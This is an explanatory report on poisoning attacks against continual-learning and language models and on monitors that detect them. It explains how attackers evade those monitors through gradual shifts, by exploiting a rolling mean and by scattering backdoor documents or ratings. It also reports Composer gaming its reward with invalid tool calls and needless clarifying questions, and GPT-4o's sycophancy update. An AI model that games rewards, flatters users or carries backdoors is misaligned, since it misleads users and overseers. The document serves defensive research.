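For larger models, the exact calculation takes a lot of memory. For a linear layer with 768 inputs and 100 outputs, which has 76,800 weights, the matrices would contain about 18 billion numbers. An approximation that keeps only their diagonals reduces this to a few hundred thousand.

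### The formal threshold

For the proof, Hu and Duan replace the comparison with recent scores by the threshold

θₜ = √( (σ²T/α) [tr(E₁ᵀE₁) + tr(E₂ᵀE₂)] ).

Here σ² is the variance of the ordinary label noise, and α is the permitted probability of any false alarm in the whole stream. E₁ and E₂ describe how noise in the last two tasks affects the score, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With K poisoned tasks, the expected squared error of the final weights is then O(K²/(αT)), or O(K²/T) for a fixed α.

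This threshold is very permissive because it has to hold for noise of any distribution. In the running example, with 100 tasks and α = 5%, the threshold is 2, so the attacker could shift a batch mean by 63 standard errors without triggering an alarm. If the noise were normal, a threshold of about 0.16 would give the same protection against false alarms. Hu and Duan also provide a tighter version for noise with few extreme values.

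Convergence is still possible because the penalty in the proof grows with every task, so the final model weights all past data about equally. The size of an undetected shift can grow with √T, but each task contributes only 1/T of the result, so K such shifts move the result by about K/√T, whose square is K²/T. Ten undetected shifts of 2 in 100 tasks would move the final mean by 0.2, a large error at that point in the stream. A learner that gives recent data a constant weight, as the toy model does, lacks this protection.

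The other assumptions are also restrictive. The proof covers linear regression in which every clean task has the same true weights, so the true relationship between inputs and labels never changes. The attacker can alter labels but not inputs.

### Ten poisoned tasks out of 100

The experiments go beyond the proof in some respects. Hu and Duan randomly divided the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 into 100 tasks of 500 images. For CIFAR-100, a pretrained network with fixed weights turned each image into 768 features, and only a linear layer continued to learn. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch. In both cases, the attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks, and the detector raised an alarm if the score exceeded 2.5 times the mean of the last five scores.

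The method detected all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the defended learner's accuracy stayed close to that of a learner that was not attacked, while undefended learners improved more slowly. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly steady during the attacks, so an operator monitoring it would not have noticed them, but the score rose sharply during each attack.

The attacks on CIFAR-100 were obvious. The attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features, which moved each image by 10 × √768, or about 277. If the features had a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary image would lie only about 28 from the centre, and a simple comparison of batch means would also reveal the attack. The attack also changed the inputs, which the proof doesn't allow. The data was divided into tasks at random, so the clean tasks never differed systematically, and the experiment doesn't measure how often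 the method would reject a task with new classes or a real change in the world.

The most important omission in Hu and Duan's defence is gradual poisoning through many small shifts, which an operator may fear most. The earlier attack raises the mean by 0.005 per batch, but the difference between neighbouring batches already varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.045, so the attack need never produce an unusual score. Hu and Duan class this as a frequent, shifted attack, for which they prove that no guarantee exists, so their defence offers little against it.

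An attacker can also exploit the rolling mean, because each high score that is accepted raises the next limit. Ignoring chance variation, an attacker who always stays just below 2.5 times the mean of the last five scores can increase the score twelvefold in six tasks. A fixed limit calculated from trusted tasks would prevent this, but it would have to allow for legitimate changes.

### Poisoning one whole task

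Pawlak and colleagues study a much weaker attacker, who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model, the other tasks, or when the operator will use the data. The first section described how blurring one of a task's two classes affected a sequence of five small tasks.

The damage also lasts in longer sequences. In one experiment, the network first learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100, then ten more in each of five further tasks. Distorting every image in the fourth task lowered the final accuracy over all 100 classes from 48.8% to 39.1%, although the last two tasks were clean. Distorting only half of that task's classes lowered it to 39.9%. On a dataset with 200 classes, the same two attacks lowered it from 41.3% to 29.7% and 35.1% respectively.

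A stronger penalty against forgetting doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, making the penalty ten times stronger reduced the loss of accuracy on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 points but increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points.

Their defence saves the model before each task and tests afterwards whether the task changed it in an unusual way.

1. Run the task's data through the model before and after training, and average the activations in each layer.
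2. Measure how far each layer's average has moved, and add up these distances from the first layer to the last.
3. Express how steeply the running total rises as an angle.
4. If the angle is larger than a threshold, restore the saved model and skip the task.

They call this a comparison of task vectors, although it compares activations instead of weights. The threshold comes from one early task that the operator trusts. Training on that task several times with different random seeds gives a range of ordinary angles.

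| Threshold | Clean tasks accepted | Attacks detected, all classes distorted | Attacks detected, half the classes distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| 90th percentile of clean angles | 98% | 85% | 70% |
| 75th percentile of clean angles | 80% | 95% | 80% |

The middle threshold gave the best balance, but the test was small. The published percentages match a test with 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, so accepting 98% of clean tasks corresponds to one false alarm. That mix doesn't fit the paper's statement that 8% of tasks were poisoned. If 8% were, the middle threshold would detect 56 of the 80 half-distorted tasks in every 1,000 and reject about 20 clean ones, so about a quarter of its alarms would be false.

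A milder distortion is harder to detect but does less damage. Mixing several sources within each task may be a better defence. The attack needs nearly all the pictures in a class, so it should be much less effective if other contributors supply a fifth of each class.

### Poisoned memories

When an operator can't store old examples for replay, a generative model can learn to imitate them and produce substitutes during later tasks. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) found a way to corrupt these substitutes while the current task still looks normal (*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*).

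The attacker mislabels a quarter of a task's images and adds a faint trigger to each. A second network designs a different trigger for every image, changing at most 5% of its pixels. Another 15% of the images keep their correct labels but carry a trigger made for some other image. The classifier learns to make mistakes only when an image carries the trigger made for it, so it still classifies clean images correctly.

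The generative model learns from the same data but can't reproduce triggers that vary so much, so it produces images with the wrong labels but without the triggers. In the next task, when the original data is gone, the classifier trains on these images as if they were ordinary memories and forgets what it had learned.

On five tasks of handwritten digits, the attack reduced accuracy on earlier tasks to around 25%, though it stayed high without the attack. Accuracy on each current task was close to 100%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero, so replay no longer helped. The attacker poisoned every task, using substitute models without access to the real ones. When the attacker put a trigger and a wrong label on only 5% of the digits, and borrowed triggers on another 5%, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70%. In a separate test at these rates, with a substitute classifier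 of a different design, it fell from 90% to 35%.

The variation in triggers is essential. When the trigger was always a white square in the same corner, the generative model copied it faithfully. When the triggers varied, only about 40% of the generated images contained one, even when 90% of the training images did.

Kang and colleagues then filtered the generated images with an outlier detector. This helped a little, but accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50%, partly because the poisoned generator produced noisy images that were hard to sort. A more direct precaution would be to test the generator before deleting the task's data, by training a disposable classifier only on generated images and testing it on verified real ones.

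Storing real examples avoids this particular attack. Pawlak and colleagues repeated their single-task attack on CIFAR-10 against a learner that stored 2,000 examples, with all those from earlier tasks clean. Accuracy on the earlier and later tasks hardly changed. But when the attacker distorted the whole task, final accuracy on that task fell from 74.8% to zero, whereas a learner without stored examples reached 39.9%. The network trained on clean pictures of other classes alongside the blurred ones, so it could probably recognise the poisoned classes by their blur alone and therefore never assigned a sharp picture to them.

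Hu and Duan found a similar limit with a learner that stores five or ten examples per class. It resisted occasional shifted attacks better than a learner with only a penalty, because clean old examples diluted the poisoned task. The learner with stored examples did much worse when the attacker could add carefully chosen noise to every task.

The store also has to remain clean. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic, and it fails once an attacker can poison more than one task. A learner that fills its store from accepted batches will keep some poisoned examples and retrain on them in every later task, even after the attacker has stopped.

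## Language models that keep training on new data

Most experiments so far have used images, malware or network traffic. Language models train on far more data, and much of it comes from people their developers know nothing about. New data reaches these models in four main ways. Developers collect fresh web text for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how a text continues. They write or buy examples of good answers for fine-tuning, which teaches the model how to respond. They gather users' ratings of the model's answers. Some also use reinforcement learning while the model is in use, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever users reacted well to.

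### Updates every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models unusually often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model learns to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each version to users and collects their reactions for the next training step, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

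Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands, in this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round of training turns billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions into rewards. ChatGPT changed more slowly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT.

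| Model | New training signal | Time between versions | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |
| Composer | Users' reactions to its work | As little as five hours | Automatic test suites |
| GPT-4o | Example answers and several reward signals | Two to three months on average | Automatic tests, trials by experts, safety tests, and a trial with a small group of users |

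Live training makes it hard to choose a reference, because each version of the model produces the data for the next. After one round of improvements, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often. A monitor with a fixed reference would raise an alarm at this change, even though the training had worked as intended. Resetting the reference after every update would have the same weakness as a sliding reference.

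Composer twice learned to exploit its reward. In one case, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Through monitoring, Jackson and colleagues noticed that the share of responses containing edits had begun to fall steeply, and they changed the reward. They found the problem by measuring the model's behaviour, and a check for faulty records might have found nothing wrong.

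### 250 poisoned documents

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, so a larger dataset would require more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

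The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest used 260 billion tokens. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

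Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 marks a noticeable decline in quality. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

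The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the documents' share of the training data was more than 20 times smaller.

An average over the whole dataset can't reveal so few documents. Suppose an ordinary document has 1,000 tokens, so that the largest dataset holds 260 million documents, and the monitor computes one number for each with a standard deviation of 1. If all 250 poisoned documents lie ten standard deviations from the mean, they move the average by

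250 × 10 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.00001.

The standard error of the average is 1/√260,000,000, or about 0.00006, so the poison moves the average by about a sixth of a standard error. To move it by three standard errors, each poisoned document would have to lie more than 190 standard deviations from the mean. The average loss is no better for detection, since it would rise by only 0.000016 over the dataset even if every poisoned token had a loss 10 higher than ordinary text.

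Splitting the data into batches helps only if the poisoned documents arrive together. If all 250 were in one batch of 10,000 documents, they would move its mean by 25 standard errors. If they were spread at random over the dataset's 26,000 batches, about 99% of the batches would contain none, and a single poisoned document would move its batch's mean by only a tenth of a standard error. A filter that scores each document separately could probably catch random gibberish but would have more trouble with poison written as ordinary prose.

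Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In fine-tuning, they taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

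### Replications and replies

Later experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. This threshold held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion weights.

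A more complicated behaviour required far more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs that tried to make an agent issue a hidden tool call after a trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the earlier study. Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent tended to make the call without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to detect.

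*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related objection. Writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and the largest model in the original study was far smaller than the leading ones. The result makes it plausible, but does not prove, that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model with few documents.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) partly explains the small numbers by analysing a single artificial neuron that trains on data with a poisoned share π. If the neuron can't learn new features, the trigger strength needed for the attack to work grows with π^(−1/2). If it can, it learns to detect the trigger, and the required strength grows only with π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 22, as it did between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues,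 the trigger has to be 2.2 times as strong with feature learning and 4.7 times as strong without it. Feature learning therefore makes backdoors easier to plant in this model, but the required strength still depends on the poisoned share.

The poisoned share of the data matters more for damage to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger shares of the pretraining data and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and its stage of training. Under such a law, the damage shrinks towards zero as the share does, so a few hundred documents would hardly affect general quality.

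### Getting poison into a web crawl

An attacker on the open web does not control which pages a developer collects or keeps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's page would end up in training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages to avoid disturbing real sites, then tracked the comments through a public data pipeline.

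1. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment section.
2. When they inserted a comment, the program that extracts text from the page kept it 71.9% of the time.
3. The filters for language, quality and other properties kept 5.5% of the pages with extracted comments.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents would have to target about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate assumes sites accept the automated comments, but some have protections that a saved page doesn't show.

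Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on comments that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% without poison. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, leaving the figures at 53.6% and 51.3%. Larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones. Even at this low rate, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments. Changing a general preference may therefore take much more poison than planting a trigger.

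Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In a separate test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. Because this check uses each page's history, it could flag a comment that hardly changes the average of the whole crawl.

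### What user ratings can change

Ratings give an attacker a more direct route, because the attacker doesn't have to get past a web crawler. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied users who can only write prompts and rate the answers. These users first have to get the model to produce the false claim.

The attack prompt asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers. One says that there is no such animal as a "wag", and the other describes where this invented animal lives and what it eats. The attacker gives a thumbs-up to the description and a thumbs-down to the denial. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the description when someone asks an ordinary question about wags.

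Hillel and colleagues simulated this attack with a model with 7 billion weights and 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. In multiple-choice questions about the invented entities, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. Adding the question to the attack prompt raised the second figure to 65%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

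For false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings had a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned ratings.

The average rating would not expose this attack. Suppose 60% of 10,000 ordinary ratings are positive. Adding 100 positive ratings raises the share to 60.4%, an increase of less than one standard error. If the attacker sends 60 positive and 40 negative ratings, the share doesn't change. A hundred prompts about coin flips and the same invented animal would be much easier to notice, especially from one account. But an attacker can vary the wording and use several accounts. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial providers.

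The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 examples, at most 40% of them poisoned, it did not repeat the false claims. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the claims 16% of the time. Insecure programming was an exception, since only 200 poisoned ratings led the model to turn off a security check in 60% of its solutions to coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen an existing skill more easily than it can overturn existing knowledge. The training method also matters. With a common alternative that compares pairs of answers, the rate of false claims in multiple-choice questions was only 11%.

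### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also change a model in harmful ways when nobody is trying to mislead it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

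The model generally did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial had the same weakness as testing a model on part of a corrupted day's data. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. A monitor on the incoming ratings might not have helped either, because the ratings were genuine and the change was in how much they influenced the model.

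OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

### Measuring behaviour after each update

Sycophancy tests are one way to monitor the updated model instead of its data. The operator asks the old and new versions the same questions and compares their answers. This can detect a harmful change whether it comes from poisoned data, a faulty reward or an unlucky combination of good data. But the operator learns of the change only after training, and only if the questions cover it, so these tests miss most backdoors.

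In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tried to determine how small a change such a comparison can detect. "Disposition" here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. The instrument has three sets of prompts, and a separate language model judges the answers. The first set tests whether the model turns down power or resources it doesn't need, and the second tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 questions in six wordings. The third set has 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse.

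Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all to produce changes of known strength. Each fine-tuned model was compared with a copy of the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of harmful advice from that of fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered one model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, so a comparison with the original model would have been misleading.

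Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B with and without written reasoning before its answers. Llama 3.1 8B answers directly. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers to the questions about power and resources.

| Share of harmful advice | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
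| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The smallest share the instrument detected in Qwen was 90% with reasoning on and 50% with it off. The loss of 4.7 points at a 25% share was too close to chance to count as a detection. Reasoning therefore hid a large change in the same weights, and as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change at a 75% share. An operator who tests a model only with reasoning on could miss a change that appears when someone shortens the reasoning to save money.

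Questions about the subject of the new data were more sensitive to harmful training examples. When 25% of the training advice was harmful and reasoning was off, the model gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions, compared with none after training only on correct advice. But the operator has to know which subject to test. Even a 25% share was 1,500 harmful examples, far more than a typical backdoor requires.

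Kaplan measured false alarms by comparing two sets of answers from each of 40 model versions. The three question sets gave 2, 1 and 0 false alarms out of 40, where a 5% rate would give 2 on average. These comparisons don't include every source of error, because the same model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Even a 5% rate would be too high for frequent updates, because an operator who releases a model every five hours and uses all three question sets would get about five false alarms a week.

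### A reference that moves with the model

Kaplan compared separate fine-tunes of one starting model and did not test a series of updates. In a series, the reference could move gradually, as a sliding reference does for data.

Suppose each update lowers the share of acceptable answers by 0.5 points, and the operator compares each version with the previous one. With reasoning on, the instrument has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.2 points, which implies a standard error of 1.14 points. Each update would raise an alarm about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. After 20 updates, the share of acceptable answers would have fallen by 10 points, but the operator would have seen an average of 1.4 alarms, compared with 1 if nothing had changed.

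Comparing every version with the original model would probably reveal the decline after about seven updates, but it would also flag side effects of harmless training, such as the drop in refusals after training on correct medical advice. If the model must never refuse fewer harmful requests, the operator may want that alarm. But the original goes out of date, like any fixed reference, for traits that should change with new data, such as tone and subject knowledge.

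A matched reference like Kaplan's avoids this problem only if it has been trained separately on clean data. If the operator starts both copies from the latest released model, both contain any earlier damage, and comparing them won't reveal it. To avoid this, the operator could maintain a second model that starts from the original and trains only on verified data. That model would need as many verified examples as the released model receives new ones, and an operator who had that many could train the released model on them instead.
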